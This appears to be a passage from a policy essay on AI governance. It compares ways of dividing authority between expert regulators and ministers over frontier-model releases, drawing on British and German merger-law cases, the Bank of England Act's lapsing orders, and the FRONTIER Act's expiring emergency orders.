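The simplest way for a legislature to split the decision between experts and politicians is to let an expert body recommend and a minister decide, as Canada's amended bill did with its Commissioner. The value of the recommendation then depends on who sees it. The FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Secretary consult the Under Secretary but does not require the advice to be in writing or the final order to mention it. The U.S. House of Representatives text also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but they would advise on licences for private assessors, not on emergency orders. If the panels also advised on those orders, and their advice went to Congress with the order, it would be harder for a Secretary to ignore a warning without Congress knowing.

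A second arrangement lets the regulator decide but allows a minister to override it with published reasons. British merger law is an example. In October 2008 the Office of Fair Trading advised that Lloyds TSB's takeover of another bank, HBOS, could seriously reduce competition and needed a full investigation. Peter Mandelson, the business secretary, allowed the takeover to go ahead to protect financial stability, and published the advice along with his reasons. A tribunal rejected a challenge to his decision that December. HBOS's bad loans then left the combined bank dependent on state support. Publication did not guarantee a good decision, but it showed who had made it and what the regulator had advised.

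Germany separates the competition assessment from the political decision more clearly. The Federal Cartel Office considers only competition, and the economics minister may then permit a merger it has blocked if there is an overriding public interest. The minister must first obtain an opinion from a separate expert commission. In 2016 Sigmar Gabriel used this power to let the supermarket group Edeka buy a rival, against the commission's advice and without the office having to change its finding. The commission's chair resigned in protest, and a court suspended the permission because of doubts about the minister's impartiality.

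This separation would suit frontier models. Testers could state how dangerous a model was without having to decide whether its benefits justified the danger, and the minister could not disguise a political choice as a scientific one. Some of the reasons would have to stay secret, but a legislative committee with security clearances could read them in full.

Ministers should be able to override the regulator more easily to stop a release than to allow one, because nobody can recall published weights. There is a good case for letting a minister impose a short stop alone but requiring the regulator's agreement or a judge's approval before an open-weight release goes ahead against expert advice. This would also make lobbying less effective, since a developer could not get its model released by persuading the minister alone.

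A minister's power to halt an AI release can be safer if its orders expire automatically. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury take over the Bank's power to set monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, though this has never been used. The Treasury must put any such order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. An AI law could closely copy this arrangement, letting a minister act within hours and having legislators decide within weeks whether the order should continue.

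The FRONTIER Act's orders also expire, after 45 or 90 days, but the Secretary who issued a final order decides whether to renew it. Expiry prevents forgotten orders from remaining in force, but it gives less protection against a Secretary who holds a grudge. It also lets the developer lobby against renewal every three months, even though a model that could help make a pathogen can still do so after the order expires. Letting the order lapse by default is tolerable for a closed model, because the government can issue another if the danger becomes clearer. For open weights, it would be safer to keep the ban in force until a court ruled on the renewal, with a deadline for the ruling so that the government could not prolong the ban by delaying the case.
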